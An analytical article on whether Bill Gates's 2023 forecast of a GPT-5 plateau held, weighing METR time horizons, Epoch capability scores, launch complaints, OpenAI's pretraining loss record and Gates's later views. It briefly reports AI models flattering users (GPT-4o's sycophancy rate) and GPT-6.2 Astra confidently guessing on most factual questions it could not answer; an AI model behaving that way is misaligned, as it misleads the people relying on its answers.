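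At launch, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about five minutes for GPT-4. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised both estimates after expanding the task set from 170 to 228, which widened the gap from about 25-fold to about 61-fold. The estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5, but the bottom of GPT-5's range is still 17 times the top of GPT-4's. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, and Epoch AI now lists GPT-5 at 3 hours 23 minutes, which is still far longer than GPT-4's horizon.

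### Was the step smaller than the one before?

Using the launch estimates, Epoch AI calculated that the horizon grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Obsolete took a similar pair of figures as a sign of a relative slowdown, but noted that GPT-5 had arrived after a shorter interval. That interval accounts for the difference, and the pace had not fallen. The horizon doubled every 6.6 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (5.2 doublings in 34 months) and every 6.2 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (4.6 doublings in 29 months).

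Gates's standard for a major improvement, however, was the whole leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-5 did not match it on these figures, since the second half of that leap alone was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By that standard, one could still say he was right, though few people would call a 25-fold gain "not much better".

Older benchmarks seem to support a slowdown more strongly, but scores near the maximum are a poor basis for judging either way. Alex Wilkins, who wrote in New Scientist that GPT-5's gains were modest, pointed Obsolete to two of these benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 86 percent, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the three models scored 0, 67 and 93.4 percent. GPT-4 gained more points on HumanEval than GPT-5, which had only 33 left to gain. Measured by the share of failures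 eliminated, GPT-5's improvement was larger, because it eliminated four fifths of GPT-4's failures while GPT-4 had eliminated two thirds of GPT-3's.

### What people already had

GPT-5 scores 23.8 ECI points higher than GPT-4, but o3, which scores 147.1 according to Epoch AI, was already 20.9 points higher than GPT-4 in April 2025. GPT-5 added the remaining 2.9 points in August, about an eighth of the total gain.

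METR's launch estimates show the same pattern. GPT-5's horizon was about 25 times GPT-4's but only 1.5 times o3's. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, users would have seen the whole improvement at once. Measured on ECI, that improvement was nearly twice the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which had astonished early users of ChatGPT. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5" when it announced the model in December 2024, and that o3 would probably have seemed more worthy of the name.

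A small step after four months was also about what the trend implied. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to the best reasoning models gives 150.1 on the day of GPT-5's release. GPT-5 is one of the models used to fit the line, so the match is a little less impressive, but it does not suggest a stall.

Competitors had narrowed the gap further. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had reached 146.9 a month earlier. GPT-5 ranked first of the 136 models Epoch AI was tracking, but Grok 4 scored 16 percent to GPT-5's 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles.

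How much a user gained from GPT-5 depended on which model they had used before and where the router sent their questions. Paying customers who already chose o3 for hard problems got a modest improvement. People who had only used GPT-4o could see a very large one, but only on questions that went to the reasoning model.

### Complaints at the launch

Many users were unhappy with GPT-5. Windows Central's *Sam Altman Touted GPT-5 as Revolutionary* (2025) collected complaints that the model was slower than its predecessors, gave short replies, ignored instructions and made basic mistakes. One user thought AI was "hitting diminishing returns" in coding. Others disliked the tone, and one called the new ChatGPT a "corporate beige zombie". A Reddit user quoted by Mein-MMO complained that paying subscribers reached their usage limits within an hour and could no longer choose another model.

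OpenAI was partly responsible for this reception. Altman had said that GPT-5 was like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject, and the launch presentation contained misleading graphs. The router also malfunctioned, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts, and OpenAI withdrew the older models without warning. Altman acknowledged that the router fault had made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and raised their usage limits.

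The change of tone was partly deliberate. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less, and reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent in its tests. It acknowledged that such a change can lower user satisfaction. People who missed GPT-4o's warmth had a real grievance, but their complaint doesn't show whether GPT-5 could solve harder problems.

Reliability is closer to what Gates had discussed in 2023, when he forecast that AI would become more accurate within two to five years. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5's answers were about 45 percent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error when both models could search the web. When GPT-5 used reasoning, its answers were about 80 percent less likely to contain one than o3's. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7 percent of the time, compared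 with 9 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-5 had simply got worse.

### The essays about a plateau

Commentators soon drew conclusions about AI progress in general. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article from the news site Puck, described a shift from giant leaps to incremental gains as a defining feature of the industry. The New Yorker published an article titled "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

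The University of Edinburgh essay suggested that GPT-5's router might be an admission that language models could not improve much further, since OpenAI was now working on how to use its models rather than on the models themselves. This is possible, but a router would also save money even if models were still improving, because easy questions do not need an expensive model. OpenAI said that it planned to combine the parts into a single model. Gates had also named metacognition as the way forward in 2024, and he included in it deciding how much thought a question deserves.

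Some experienced testers were unimpressed too. Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that most of the people whose judgment he trusted considered the model an incremental improvement. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no improvement in mathematical work. Their opinions deserve more weight than complaints about tone, but they too were comparing GPT-5 with the models of summer 2025.

### The articles that declared Gates right

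The disappointment led several writers to revisit the *Handelsblatt* interview. Even before the launch, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* had named Gates among those who predicted the plateau. The article relied on a report by The Information that internal tests showed a much smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The Information also reported that Orion had struggled because changes to pretraining that worked in small models had not carried over to larger ones, and because good web data was running out.

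After the launch, Woznicki wrote on the gaming site Gamepressure that Gates's words were "proving true in practice" (*Bill Gates already said 2 years ago that ChatGPT-5 wouldn't be a revolution*). He credited Windows Central with recalling the interview. Mein-MMO concluded that the assessment "seems to have come true" and credited Gamepressure's Polish sister site. Benzinga, a financial news site, also revived the prediction, drawing on The Decoder's 2023 report. The sites were therefore largely repeating one story, so the number of articles adds little evidence for it.

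Their evidence was thin. Mein-MMO relied on Reddit comments about short answers, personality and usage limits. Woznicki cited GPT-5's bad reception, MIT Technology Review's judgment that it was more refined than revolutionary, and Bloomberg's November 2024 report about disappointing models. The Bloomberg report is good evidence about scaling, but it concerned Orion, which became GPT-4.5. Neither article compared GPT-5's performance with that of the version of GPT-4 Gates had been talking about.

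Obsolete's main reply was that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only weeks or months old, whereas in 2023 people had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Obsolete wrote that GPT-4 would be "dead on arrival" if it came out in August 2025. GPT-4 could take in 33,000 tokens at a time, compared with 400,000 for GPT-5, and processing a million tokens cost $37.50, compared with $3.44 for GPT-5.

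*Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that AI progress had not stalled but that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4, because it was mainly a new product rather than a new base model. A commenter replied that the step was enormous. The post and the comment partly addressed different questions, since a system can be far more capable than GPT-4 without a much larger base model.

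### What user opinion can show

User opinion can reveal things that benchmarks miss. Someone who mainly wants help with emails may not benefit from a jump in competition mathematics, and can reasonably say that GPT-5 is not much better. There are many such users, and Gates was speaking to a general newspaper about a product the public used. Their experience is evidence that the gains were uneven and that GPT-4 was already good enough for many ordinary purposes.

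The reception is much weaker evidence of how far GPT-5 had advanced beyond GPT-4. Few users in August 2025 had recently used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and they would remember how it felt compared with GPT-3.5. People who post complaints are not a representative sample, and in the first days some of them were judging a faulty router. Commercial demand is no better a measure. Altman told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after the release, but he had an obvious interest in saying so, and companies may buy a model because it is cheaper. A blind trial, in which people rated answers from GPT-5 and the original GPT-4 on their own tasks, would have tested Gates's claim far better than a comparison with what they had been using the week before.

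## From late 2025 to December 2026: later models, new training data and Gates's change of view

The models released in the sixteen months after GPT-5 improved on it a great deal, even on tests that researchers had designed to be difficult for them. This suggests that GPT-5 did not mark the start of a plateau.

### Progress after GPT-5

ARC-AGI-2 is the visual puzzle test on which GPT-5 scored 10 percent. A model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

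Reasoning models are less suited to freelance work than to puzzles with exact answers. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real freelance projects that clients had paid for, to measure how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its own model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That model still fell short on more than half the projects, but the gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that models were improving only at work a computer can grade.

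Time horizons also lengthened quickly. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, less than four months after GPT-5 came out. That figure was about twice METR's launch estimate for GPT-5. When METR updated its estimates in early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, down from seven months in METR's original estimate. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold under the original estimate.

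The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact, although it often has only a few attempts to average. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional.

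By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's method needs tasks that the best models fail about half the time. As models improve, METR needs tasks that take people longer, so timing people on them costs more.

### OpenAI's record of its own pretraining

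None of these tests separates pretraining from what companies do afterwards. The best evidence on pretraining came on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Because the code was private, the models could not have memorised it from the web.

Pachocki cares about this number because a good predictor is also a good compressor. A program that uses a model's predictions to compress text needs about −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the model gave the probability p. Averaged over a text, this gives

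bits per token = loss / ln 2

OpenAI's code would take up about 1.30 bits per token with GPT-4o's loss of about 0.903, and 1.26 with GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876. To predict text this well, a model has to learn a great deal about what the text describes, and Pachocki sees most other techniques as ways of "harnessing" the resulting intelligence. Kaplan explains that Pachocki also wanted AI companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

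Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-5's loss was also similar. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a lower loss that was about the same as GPT-5.5's in 2026. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. An unreleased internal OpenAI model had an even lower loss.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the record. In the fit, loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit, so it did not produce the steep second line.

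To see what these rates mean, it helps to convert loss to perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall of 0.022 in loss multiplies perplexity by e^−0.022, or 0.978. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 14 percent a year after it. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.027 lower than GPT-4o's, which equals about fifteen months of progress at the old rate or two months at the new one.

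Between February and mid-November 2026, the second line falls by about 0.12. The first line falls by at most 0.09 over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to the break. If a model typically gave the correct token a probability of 40 percent, a fall of 0.12 would raise that probability to about 45 percent.

The scaling formula has diminishing returns, so steady growth in computation should produce slower and slower progress. Such a speed-up is therefore surprising, and it requires much faster growth in computation, better methods, or both.

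### Could the pattern be an artifact?

The exact ratio is uncertain, because only a few models fall after the break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from the Swedish news site Techkoll, gives METR's range as four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI also acknowledged that its test sample was small.

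Mowshowitz raises a more technical problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, than GPT-4o did. Loss is an average per token, and the newer tokenizer tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. If the negative logarithms for a file add up to 1,000, the loss is 0.91 when the older tokenizer produces 1,100 tokens and 0.95 when the newer one produces 1,050, even though the model predicted the file equally well in both cases. This difference is larger than GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o.

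It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the 2024 change of tokenizer. If it did not, the flat stretch after GPT-4 may hide some progress. But the tokenizer change cannot explain why loss started falling quickly in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that companies now put more emphasis on code when training their models, so a test on code would exaggerate recent progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against this. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download and measured their base models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result. But Ivanov did not have access to OpenAI's models, so Ord could still be right about them.

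### Why OpenAI's loss stopped falling

For almost three years, the base models behind most of OpenAI's products barely improved at prediction. "GPT technology" had plateaued by OpenAI's own main measure, starting with GPT-4, the model Gates had named. This is the best support for the broader reading of his forecast, that scaling up pretraining no longer produced worthwhile gains.

The slow phase in METR's fit includes the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which had astonished users, so a small annual fall in loss does not prove that users gained little. Because that step also raises the average rate of decline, loss must have fallen more slowly than 0.022 a year after GPT-4.

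A flat line could mean that larger training runs had stopped working for everyone, or only for OpenAI. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI completed no successful full-scale pretraining run for a long time after GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is an exception, since OpenAI finished it and it had a lower loss. But the models that followed, up to GPT-5.2, had losses near GPT-4's, so OpenAI evidently did not base its main products on GPT-4.5.

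In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that the sudden improvement of 2026 came mostly from a backlog of improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then scaled up with computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. gw inferred a gap of five to six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time for another.

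gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim to have proved it. It fits the dates well. If it is right, the steep line after February 2026 is partly catching up and may not last, but the flat line before it was not a limit of the technology either. The research kept advancing while OpenAI failed to get it into a finished model.

Anthropic's record is the best check on this explanation. Kaplan published it on 4 December 2026, and METR added a comparison to its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so these curves can't show which had the better base model at a given time. But if one company's pretraining kept improving while the other's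 was flat, the technology had not reached a general limit.

Raschka read OpenAI's chart more simply, as confirmation of what he had said all along, that pretraining was not plateauing. He is right about the general method, and GPT-4.5 had already shown that a much larger run could lower the loss. But "not plateauing" is too generous a description of OpenAI's main models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Raschka also wished for the same chart with training computation in place of dates. That would help a great deal, because a company that uses no more computation to train its base models should not expect their loss to fall much.

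The figures Anthropic has released suggest that size was not the main source of improvement. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. On the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed about ten times that. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, though he still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for research. Pretraining therefore continued to improve, but not mainly in the way people expected in 2023, by making each model much larger than the last.

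### How much the lower loss helped

The sevenfold faster fall in loss did not make models improve seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own similar index, the METR Capability Index. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation in an unfinished research note. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and progress in that skill can raise test scores while the base model hardly changes. In their account, OpenAI's progress came largely from this skill for a time, and later more from better prediction. Since neither index limits how much a model writes, both trends could stay smooth while the source of the gains changed.

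Ivanov's data give an idea of how fast models improve without any help from pretraining. Using the 19 models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted an equation of this form:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The last term measures how much newer models gain over older ones when their base models predict equally well. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a range of 4.8 to 9.0, while the best downloadable reasoning models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. So if pretraining had plateaued, these models would still have improved about half as fast as they did. Ivanov acknowledges that the leading companies' models may behave differently.

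Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this was because Anthropic began using large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Many people instead credit coding agents that help with AI research. On nostalgebraist's view, each company's pace roughly doubled once, rather than the whole field's pace doubling twice, and even some of the striking progress of 2026 came from the method that began with o1.

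### Gates after GPT-5

Gates had already changed his tone when the articles of August 2025 declared him right. In a CNN interview at the start of that month, a week before GPT-5 came out, he said of AI, "It's improving at a rate that surprises me". *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that ‘surprises’* (Coacci, 2025) reports that his example was deep research, a feature he used a few times a day to gather and summarise material on complicated questions. He also said that AI could not yet do the most complex coding tasks, and that experts disagreed about whether this would take one or two years or closer to ten.

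In his annual letter of January 2026, Gates warned that when people predict human-level AI soon and it doesn't arrive on time, others conclude that it never will. He wrote that there is "no upper limit on how intelligent AIs will get" and again used the word "plateau", as he had in 2023: "I believe the advances will not plateau before exceeding human levels." *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026) reproduces the passage.

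The sentence does not strictly contradict what he told *Handelsblatt* in 2023. He was talking then about the next model, and someone can expect a pause at GPT-4 and still believe that machines will eventually overtake people. The letter is therefore not a retraction, but his emphasis had reversed, and nothing in the letter suggests that he thought progress had paused or was about to.

By August 2026 Gates was worried that AI was moving too fast. He published a long essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), calling for a plan to make sure AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* reports that he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. He would probably have supported a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but did not expect one.

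"I was shocked by ChatGPT, and I was shocked by Claude Code", Gates told the technology news site GeekWire in an interview, referring to Anthropic's coding agent. He had not expected a "statistical machine" to learn, in effect, to read, or AI to write better code than people. The first shock came before his prediction and the second after it. A year before the interview, he had listed the most complex coding among the things AI could not do. He also admitted that problems with controlling AI, which he had thought were many years away, were already appearing.

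Gates does not seem to have publicly defended or withdrawn the 2023 prediction. He does not mention it in the letter, and coverage of his essay and interviews does not show him returning to it. His surprise at the pace is good evidence that events differed from what he expected, but he has not said which expectations were wrong.

### The other forecasts from the interview

Gates expected AI to get cheaper, and for a given level of ability it did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented two lower-cost models in September 2026, the same month as the flagship GPT-6 Astra. His figure of three cents per query is no longer a useful standard, because a single request can now involve far more work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) found that Astra solved research calculations in physics for under $3 each. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day.

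His forecast of reliable applications within two to five years runs until October 2028, and the results so far are mixed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, compared with 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the firm's October results. Gates wrote about medical advice in his January letter that developers "still have work to do on reliability".

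The chip shortage continues three years after Gates predicted a solution, and it has spread to memory. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of available memory capacity, and expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Gates gave no date for a solution, so he may still be right.

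He expected researchers to work out within about a decade how the models function inside, and they have made some progress. Cammarata (2026) estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Knowing the jobs of individual neurons is still a long way from explaining how millions of them together produce an answer.
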